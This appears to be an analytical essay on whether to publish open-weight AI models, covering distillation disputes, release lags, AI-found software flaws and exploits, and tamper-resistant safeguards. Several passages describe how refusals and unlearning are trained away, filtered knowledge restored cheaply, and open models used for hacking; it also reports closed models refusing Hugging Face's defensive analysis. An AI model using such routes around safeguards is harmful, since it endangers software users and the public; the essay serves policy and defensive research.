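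The dispute grew after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Hamit (2026) reported in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that some experts doubted this because Fable had come out so shortly before K3. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Training on Claude's outputs might well cause this, but so might training on web pages that contain many of Claude's conversations.

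Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and said that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that at least one American company, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

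Chinese documents leave little doubt that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other records and found Chinese researchers using American models to generate answers and code for training domestic ones (Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself. Chinese officials defended it to their American counterparts as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

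The best evidence that distillation matters comes from attempts to stop it. Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5, partly because closed developers had become better at blocking distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Reuters, in The Business Times). This explanation relies on one anonymous source, and large models run late for many reasons. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 in November, built on an existing model, and claimed that a new design let it match models three to four times its size. If that is true, Z.ai can still make progress while its access to American models shrinks.

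A thief who copied a closed model's weights could publish the full model the same day, eliminating the lag without any follower having to train a model. The 2026 accusations don't help estimate how likely this is, because when American officials speak of stolen technology in this dispute, they mean outputs that developers collected through accounts, not copied weights.

### The argument that others would publish anyway

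Many people conclude from all this that a single developer achieves little by withholding its weights. The argument has three premises:

1. Other developers will soon publish the weights of equally capable models.
2. Their decision doesn't depend on yours.
3. The harm depends on the best model anyone can download, not on how many such models there are.

If all three are true, withholding a model prevents harm only until someone else's equivalent appears. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, comes close to this view for hacking. He reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful offensive capabilities from malicious actors.

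The harm avoided can be written as

harm avoided = H × L

where H is the harm the published weights would add each month and L is the number of months until an equivalent appears. Suppose H is 10 units, whatever the unit. With a lag of three months, the developer avoids 30 units of harm by withholding. With a lag of twelve months it avoids 120.

The world also loses the model's benefits during those months. If the benefits are worth B units a month and would also last only until the equivalent appeared, the net gain from withholding is (H − B) × L. With benefits of 4 units a month, withholding gains 18 units over a three-month lag and 72 over a twelve-month lag. With benefits of 15 units, publishing is better at either lag. A short lag therefore reduces the difference between the two choices without changing which is better. It favours publishing only when withholding causes a loss that doesn't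 shrink with the lag, such as customers permanently leaving for a rival.

Nobody knows the lag in advance, and relying on the most likely figure can understate the expected harm avoided. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that an equivalent model will appear in three months and a 20% chance that it will take twelve. The expected lag is then 4.8 months. At 10 units of harm avoided per month, the expected harm avoided is 48 units, compared with 30 for the most likely lag of three months.

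The argument goes wrong when every developer relies on it. For example, four developers might reach the same capability in the same month, a year before a fifth that will publish regardless. Each of the four expects the other three to publish at once, so each concludes that its own restraint would prevent nothing, and all four publish. Each forecast is correct, but only because the others made the same one. If all four had held back, they would have prevented 120 units of harm over the year. If they instead reach the capability three months apart, each can prevent only 30 units by holding back alone, but together they could still prevent 120.

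What the four could achieve together depends on the fifth developer. If it would publish after one month, even perfect coordination prevents only 10 units. The people who make this argument are therefore right to ask who the least cautious capable developer is and how far behind it is. Few companies are close enough to the frontier to matter here, so an agreement is easier to imagine than it would be among hundreds, but several of these companies are in China, under a different government.

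### Where the premises are weak

The claim that others will soon publish an equivalent is a forecast about one dangerous ability, while measured lags describe the past and differ between abilities. Forecasts are less certain because they depend on assumptions about things such as compute, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* For example, GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on most cyber tasks but was far behind Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so the four-month lag gave no good reason to expect an equivalent of Mythos Preview within four months.

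Falling costs make it likely that rivals will match a model's capabilities, but an open-weight equivalent will exist only if one of them decides to release its weights. Alibaba and Meta have both withheld the weights of some of their best models.

Developers' decisions to release open weights seem to depend on what others do. After DeepSeek published R1, several other Chinese developers released open weights, and Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek as a reason for opening its ERNIE 4.5. Newsio (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Chinese open models had influenced his company's decision to release open weights. In these cases one release encouraged others, so the harm from publishing a model's weights includes some of the harm from the releases that follow.

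Altman had earlier expected the opposite effect. In a 2022 email to OpenAI's board, quoted in Willison (2026), he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. If he was right, a developer could reduce later releases by others by publishing a modest model first. There are more public examples of releases that prompted imitation, but companies rarely announce that they dropped a plan because a rival released a model first, so the public record undercounts releases that discouraged others.

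Followers that distil also depend on leaders more directly. If a developer withholds a model's weights but sells access to it, rivals can still train on its outputs. The developer can slow them by blocking suspicious accounts or by limiting its strongest model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Publishing the weights removes both options. Anyone can then generate as many outputs as their hardware allows, without an account, and can see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which closed services don't normally reveal in full. So if a frontier developer published its best model on the grounds that equivalents would soon make the release harmless, it would probably make those equivalents arrive sooner.

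Some followers also publish later than they could. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to do safety work. Chip restrictions could cause much longer delays. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot rents much of its compute abroad. According to a person who knows its operations, it expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses that access entirely. If Moonshot's next release is the one that matches a withheld model, a delay of that size could double the harm avoided.

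In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that limits on distillation mainly slow updates to existing models, because developers use other models' outputs in the later stages of training. Limits on compute affect the long initial training runs behind a new flagship. Governments and closed developers therefore have some control over the lag, but it may not last. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems built around Chinese chips, and the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be a critical year for showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

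A new model can add harm even if it is no more capable than existing ones. If it is much cheaper or can run on ordinary hardware, it gives more people access to the same abilities. In July, Kimi K3 cost $15 per million tokens of output, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. The claim that only the best available model matters is reasonable for an attacker with money and skill, who will use whatever works best, but it is less convincing for everyone else.

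### The July 2026 letter and the replies

These questions became a public dispute in July 2026. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and reports suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24 a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Counts of the signatories differ because companies kept joining. PPC Land reported 77 organisations at the end of July, and Willison (2026) counted 235 companies on August 2 in *Open letters about AI development*. A later August version of the letter lists about 270, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

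The signatories argue that open weights are beneficial because they spread AI through the economy, keep prices down and let customers control their own data. They don't rely on the claim that others would publish anyway. They accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want the government to act against unlawful extraction from closed models without restricting distillation in general, and to avoid early restrictions that would "drive innovation overseas". Many signatories would lose business under a ban because they sell chips or cloud services, or build products on open-weight models. They may still be right about competition, but they offer little evidence that defenders gain more than attackers.

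In a reply Anthropic published on July 27, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train its model in secret, so withholding weights wouldn't reduce that danger. He also worries about cyber and biological attacks, and thinks open weights may carry a higher risk of these. But he argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models wouldn't help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

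Amodei instead wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The first two would lengthen the lag, and the third would reduce the chance that someone publishes a dangerous equivalent at all. He acknowledges that testing would have to include China to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons out of self-interest. Anthropic would benefit commercially from slower Chinese rivals, though the case for testing also applies to its own models.

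He and the signatories disagree most clearly about whether wide access favours defenders. With software, a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw and fix it first. Amodei's counterexample is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and treatments take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. The monthly harm in the calculation could therefore be modest for one dangerous ability and enormous for another, so a general claim about openness can't determine its size. Both sides call for evaluations, but only Amodei would make them compulsory before release.

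In *The Defender’s Window*, published in August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took it as given that AI capabilities would spread. He wrote that OpenAI had released its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies had since published open-weight models only a few months behind. He expected another open-weight model, due at the end of August, to make the threat significantly worse. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* identified that model as GLM-5.3. Brockman urged organisations to use the months OpenAI's restraint had gained to find and fix their own weaknesses with AI tools, which OpenAI and other companies sell.

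A further argument is that American restraint would let Chinese models dominate open-weight AI. Altman gave this as a reason for OpenAI's release in 2025, saying that without it the world would mostly build on Chinese open models. The argument is strong for a model about as capable as the best one already available. Publishing it adds little danger, unless it is much cheaper or easier to run, and gives people an alternative to Chinese models. The argument is much weaker for a model well ahead of anything anyone can download. No Chinese developer has yet released a model that capable, and an American company that did so would give every Chinese developer a better model to use in training their own than the one they now have to reach through fake accounts.

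## What testing closed models first can achieve

Testing closed models first can reduce harm if defenders use the results to repair weaknesses before an open-weight model gains the same ability. The clearest example comes from software security. In March 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Opus 4.6 was much worse at writing exploits, which are working attacks on a flaw. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits, and these worked only in a test setting without some of Firefox's normal protections. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that defenders had the advantage for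 the moment, and urged developers to fix their software while it lasted.

Early access to a closed model gave software maintainers about four months to search their code before another developer's model nearly matched it in one test of exploit writing. Anthropic's internal tests showed that Claude Mythos Preview could turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of the main reasons Anthropic limited the model to the partners in Project Glasswing. About 50 organisations that maintain important software got access in early April and began searching their own code. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, wrote complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns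 put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

On that kind of task, defenders had less than five months between the announcement of a dangerous ability and a downloadable model that nearly matched it. GLM-5.3 trailed further on Epoch's broader cyber index, so the two models aren't necessarily equal in other ways. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, ran the Chrome comparison.

### The preparation window

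The length of the preparation window, in months, is

preparation window = L + T − D

where L is the lag, counted from the closed model's public release, T is the time between the test and that release, and D is the delay before defenders can act. D includes the time it takes to get access to the model and set up a way of using it.

L and T add up to the time between the test and the release of an equivalent open-weight model. If a developer holds its closed model back for another month, T grows by a month and L shrinks by a month. The window gets longer only if the delay also slows open-weight developers, for example by denying them outputs to train on.

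For the first Glasswing partners, D was close to zero, so their window ran from April 7 to about the end of August. Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) on June 2 that it would admit roughly 150 more organisations, which had less than three months. Everyone else depended on other models and on fixes from organisations in the programme.

A hypothetical example shows how much the length of the window can matter. Suppose 1,000 systems share a flaw that the tested model can exploit. Of these, 800 belong to organisations that update quickly, and 200 are hard to update, like many medical devices and industrial controllers. Once defenders have access, the software's maker needs a month to write a fix. Each month after that, half of the unpatched quick systems and a tenth of the unpatched slow ones install it. The test takes place one month before the closed model's release,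 so T is 1.

| Lag | Delay before defenders can act | Preparation window | Quick systems unpatched | Slow systems unpatched | Share of all systems unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 4 months | 100 of 800 | 146 of 200 | 25% |
| 7 months | 1 month | 7 months | 13 of 800 | 106 of 200 | 12% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 2 months | 400 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 58% |
| 7 months | 3 months | 5 months | 50 of 800 | 131 of 200 | 18% |

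With a one-month delay, a quarter of the systems are still unpatched after four months and an eighth after seven. Nearly all of that eighth are slow systems, which would need much more time or some other protection, such as disconnection from the internet. Two extra months of delay more than double the unpatched share when the lag is four months, but raise it by only half when the lag is seven. Giving defenders early access therefore matters most when the lag between closed and open-weight models is short.

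The real shares depend on the software and on who runs it. The case is also too optimistic in assuming that defenders find the flaw straight away and that attackers can't use it until the open-weight model is released.

### What defenders have repaired

Mozilla's experience is the best evidence that a defender can use the window well. In 2025 it fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mythos Preview found 271 of them for a single release, Firefox 150. People outside Mozilla reported 41. Mozilla's staff found the other 111, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods.

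Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high-severity, but that doesn't mean fixing them prevented 180 attacks. Mozilla bases the rating on how the browser crashes and doesn't usually check whether anyone could build an exploit. An attacker also normally needs several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection. Still, fixing this many bugs leaves attackers with fewer to choose from.

Mozilla could start using Mythos Preview with little delay because it had already built a system around Claude Opus 4.6 for finding, sorting and fixing bugs. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and most software projects have neither that many contributors nor such a system.

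Project Glasswing's results in open-source software were much weaker. By May 22, its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and listed 23,019 possible flaws, of which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, mainly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical, so the model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 flaws of all severities, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

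Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, some had probably made fixes without announcing them, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason has since become much weaker. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings in early September. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 among 37,966, an increase of only 15 recorded fixes while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings.

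The November figure works out at about 0.6%, but maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about. Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public, and 217 is about 3% of those. Some of the reports were also wrong or unhelpful. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) and VulnCheck both report that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Each such report takes time a volunteer could have spent on a real flaw.

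These counts leave out most repairs companies make to their own code. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber all those on Anthropic's list. Business customers using Anthropic's security tool with the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own software and didn't have to go through volunteers. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published about 1,550 high- or critical-severity flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Companies usually publish a flaw when they have a fix for it, so repairs probably rose sharply too.

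Outsiders have trouble checking how much safer this has made anyone. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) found the data suspicious and objected to being asked to trust Anthropic. Anthropic says it withholds details because they would help attackers until users have installed the fixes. That is a good reason to keep individual flaws secret, but Anthropic could still publish totals for the flaws its partners have fixed.

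Many flaws also remained after six months of repairs. In mid-October, OpenAI ran an unreleased model against the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for ten days. The model produced 948 working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a standard desktop version, at about $1,279 each, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Other people patched more than 100 similar bugs during the same ten days.

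### Attacks built from fixes

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone who hasn't installed the fix in more danger than before. Working backwards from a fix to an exploit used to take scarce expertise and, often, weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 25 flaws, 16 of which took attackers a month or more to exploit.

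Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much AI models had shortened the time needed to turn a security fix into a working exploit. They gave several Claude models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8 built two. On 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, where the source code isn't public, Mythos Preview again built eight, for about $2,000 each, and no other model built any. Firefox fixes had typically appeared in the browser's public code 19 days before the release that contained them. For Windows, the researchers cite a managed update service that takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's devices.

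The Firefox tests ran on the JavaScript engine alone, without the other layers of protection that an attacker would have to defeat, so the results don't mean that Mythos Preview could take over a user's browser eight times. Attackers also have to find targets, reach them and avoid detection, but the model cut the slowest step from weeks to hours.

By October an open-weight model could do something similar against the complete browser. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox fixes that were published but not yet distributed to build working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker could read files on a victim's computer just by getting the victim to visit a web page. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study. Every attack also relied on a previously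 unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in its October 27 release. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

Mozilla was one of the best-prepared defenders. It had fixed hundreds of bugs with a stronger model in the spring and had moved from monthly to roughly weekly small updates, which Firefox downloads automatically. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 still found a way into the browser. The spring fixes may well have made attacks harder and more expensive, but Epoch's results can't show by how much, because nobody ran GLM-5.3 against a version of Firefox without those fixes.

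Many other systems get updates more slowly. An Anthropic researcher reported a serious flaw in the Linux kernel, and the kernel's developers published a four-line fix in mid-October. On October 31, two major Linux distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable. Hackaday reported that someone was already scanning the internet for machines with the flaw, though mass attacks had not appeared. Users were exposed for weeks even though a defender found the flaw first and the repair was easy.

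A software developer who writes under the name jyn argues that deploying fixes is the hard part. Updating critical systems often requires an in-person visit or a staged rollout to avoid an outage, and some systems run software so old that fixes to current versions don't help them. The 2026 evidence mostly supports this argument. Defenders can now find flaws far faster than they can fix them, and can fix them faster than users install the fixes. Using part of the window to add staff and equipment for updates may therefore do more good than finding another ten thousand flaws.

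Changes that remove a whole class of flaws protect users without a race to deliver each repair before an attacker reads it. Mozilla saw models repeatedly try an attack route that people had used in earlier years and fail, because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to close it. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. Such work takes longer than a single preparation window, but it remains useful when the next model arrives.

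### Open-weight models in defence

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse the July attack after closed models refused the work. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, calls this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

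Delangue's argument applies to defenders who have skilled staff and control their own systems. Hugging Face had people who could install a large model, interpret its output and act on it at once. In a Reuters story by Baptista and Chen, Z.ai makes the related argument that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, not only the few organisations that closed developers select. Axios reported the company's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical. That is Z.ai's own count, and fixing a flaw takes much more work after it has been found.

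Hospitals, by contrast, mostly run software and devices that other companies make, so they have to wait for those companies' fixes and then install them without interrupting care. A free model that finds flaws does little to speed that up, and attackers don't have to wait. Nine days after GLM-5.2's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get the model to help with hacking. These discussions show how quickly interest forms, but they aren't evidence of successful attacks.

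Papadatos has the stronger argument for software that many slow-moving organisations depend on. Hugging Face's case still shows a real drawback of relying on closed models, and holding back open weights would not remove it. Closed developers could address it by verifying defenders in advance and relaxing safeguards for them. Anthropic had started such a programme by May, but the trouble in July suggests that these programmes don't yet reach everyone who needs them in an emergency. The model that helped Hugging Face was about four months behind the frontier on hacking tasks, so the case for open weights in defence doesn't depend on publishing the most dangerous models immediately.

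### Biology has no patch

The sequence of test, access and repair works in software because someone controls the code and can copy a repair to millions of machines almost for free. Nobody can update the human body like this. Vaccines come closest, but each usually protects against one disease or a few related ones. Researchers published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and in December Britain authorised the first vaccine tested in a large trial. Eleven months was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, but it was longer than the four-to-seven-month lag measured for hacking, and most people in the world waited even longer for a dose.

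The developers of that vaccine knew which virus they were fighting. A test might show that a closed model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, but defenders still wouldn't know which pathogen an attacker would choose. They can strengthen general protections, such as disease monitoring, stocks of masks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These are worth having, but they take years to build, so a few months' notice adds little.

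In software, delaying the release of a model's weights can reduce the monthly harm as well as postpone it, because systems repaired during the delay stay repaired. In biology, the monthly harm would be much the same after the delay as before it. A developer that finds a serious biological ability therefore has a stronger reason to keep the weights closed indefinitely, or to keep the ability out of the model, than to release the weights after a fixed number of months.

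Biological attackers are slower as well, because they need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and a model can supply only some of that. An attack might therefore come long after the weights are released. This may give defenders extra time, but nobody knows how much, and the model stays available throughout. The lag between closed and open models is also less certain in biology. The Next Web reported that SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological tasks, and found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks in the test. These results are weak evidence of how close the danger is, because answering test questions is much easier than producing a weapon.

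### Warnings and shared tests

Early testing has some value even for defenders who never get access to the closed model. In April AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* independently confirmed that the model had stronger cyber capabilities than earlier ones, especially in multi-stage attacks. Governments could act on that finding without relying on Anthropic's word. International warnings followed, as AISI has noted, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to put basic protections in place and use AI in their defence. An organisation can require stronger logins or separate its networks without access to any frontier model.

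Tests built for closed models also work on open-weight ones. Researchers developed ExploitBench with Anthropic's support, and CAISI later ran it on Kimi K3. CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored 32%, between GLM-5.2's 21% and Mythos Preview's 57%. jyn gives a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August. Different testers may use different set-ups, so the last figure isn't strictly comparable. Even so, the scores showed open-weight models catching up with Mythos Preview over the summer.

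A developer can learn little about a model's danger from a score of 54% on a test of browser exploits alone, but can learn more if a closed model with a similar score has already found hundreds of real bugs in Firefox. Other developers can use that experience to decide which scores should trigger stronger safeguards or a delay, without discovering the danger for themselves.

The warning can be exaggerated, though. Epoch AI notes that sceptics questioned the alarm about Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's researchers and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. But the low number could mean either that the flaws were never very dangerous or that defenders found them first and fixed them in time.

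Testing a closed model can't show when an open-weight equivalent will arrive, or require the open-weight model's developer to run the same tests. It can also miss abilities that the open-weight model has and the closed model lacks. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, just ahead of the 83.6% that jyn lists for the best closed model with a published result. The margin is tiny, and Z.ai and OpenAI disagree about the exact scores. But if an open-weight model reaches a dangerous ability first, testing closed models gives defenders no time to prepare.

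## Safeguards that survive modification

A developer can keep a dangerous ability out of a published model only if the protection still works when other people can change the weights. Anyone running the model can leave out the accompanying classifiers and train away its refusals. Publishing classifiers still does some good because honest companies that build on the model can use them to prevent accidents.

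Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard. Developers can only make this harder. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance by quantities such as the number of tokens or training steps (individual adjustments of the weights) needed to restore an ability.

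### Hardening a finished model

The first methods were applied to models that had already learned the dangerous material. In TAR, a method from August 2024, the developer simulates someone retraining the model for harm, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attempt achieves less. Unlearning is meant to erase the knowledge itself. In one common version, the developer trains the model until dangerous topics produce meaningless internal signals while other topics produce the usual ones.

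Researchers who invent such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them. A step usually covers several examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The defences that lasted longer tended to make the model less fluent and less knowledgeable.

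*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence because it tests many models against the same attacks. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened in different ways, one of them with TAR. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 settings for each kind, and counted only attempts that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. On a scale of harmful helpfulness from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack. They used the hardened weights published by the defences' inventors, so errors in reproducing the defences can't explain the failures.

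These defences seem to fail because they hide an ability without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do. In the paper's own experiments, a model protected by unlearning soon lost that protection after harmless further training on Wikipedia articles.

### Filtering the training data

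A model that never learned dangerous material has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. To test filtering out such material before training, O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI and the research group EleutherAI, trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. They trained one on an unfiltered collection of 550 billion tokens and the others on the same amount of text with documents related to biological threats removed.

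The filter had two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from specialist papers, and passed the other 92% or so without further checks. A small classifier could then sort the flagged documents into those to keep and those to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the language model. For most of the training text, however, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, including many harmless ones.

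The team measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing should score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a version that hid the choices. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading did not measurably drop. The general knowledge test left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with the filtered material, so it doesn't show what legitimate virologists would lose.

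The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on papers about the removed subjects. The protection withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods did. That is still only about 0.06% of the amount of text in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data.

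Getting the data may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that the public test and its accompanying papers cost over $200,000 to produce, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much harder. If they are right, filtering protects best against people who lack the expertise to collect such data, who would also gain most from a knowledgeable model. But one skilled group could restore the knowledge and share the modified model with everyone else.

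Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one when given the abstract. Combining filtering with unlearning prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and information supplied in the prompt.

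This weakness matters more as models increasingly search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper may need little help from the model. That is a fair point about one fact in an abstract, but it is less reassuring for a long project, where a model might find and combine material from dozens of papers. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model trained in a subject would search it better than one without that training, as human experts do, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

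### Newer attempts

In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second layer to filtering. They used some of the removed documents to push the model away from the unwanted subject while it was still learning everything else. In simplified form, an ordinary training step is

θ ← θ − η∇L

where θ stands for the weights, η for the size of the step and ∇L for the direction in which the prediction error grows fastest. The minus sign makes the error smaller. After every 50 ordinary steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step on the removed text with the sign reversed:

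θ ← θ + cη∇L

The model then gets worse at predicting that text, and c sets the strength of the step. Researchers used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much medical text a model had to train on before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
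|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression raised the amount of text about twentyfold over filtering alone. General ability fell only slightly, though the model became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

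All these amounts are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably largely because the measures differ. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning how they are written, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi also asked medical questions, and the suppressed models scored lower than models protected by document filtering alone throughout a longer attack. By the end, however, they were level with models protected by a finer filter that removes individual words. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) introduced that method in January.

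Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation affects a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. With this filtering, going from the smallest model to the largest produced only 36% of the usual improvement in predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% of the usual improvement for other proteins.

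The selectivity was impressive, but the protection didn't last. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, but it would have to rise enormously to stop a determined group. The difficulty of obtaining the missing data may protect a filtered language model, but it offers much less protection here because the proteins came from a public database.

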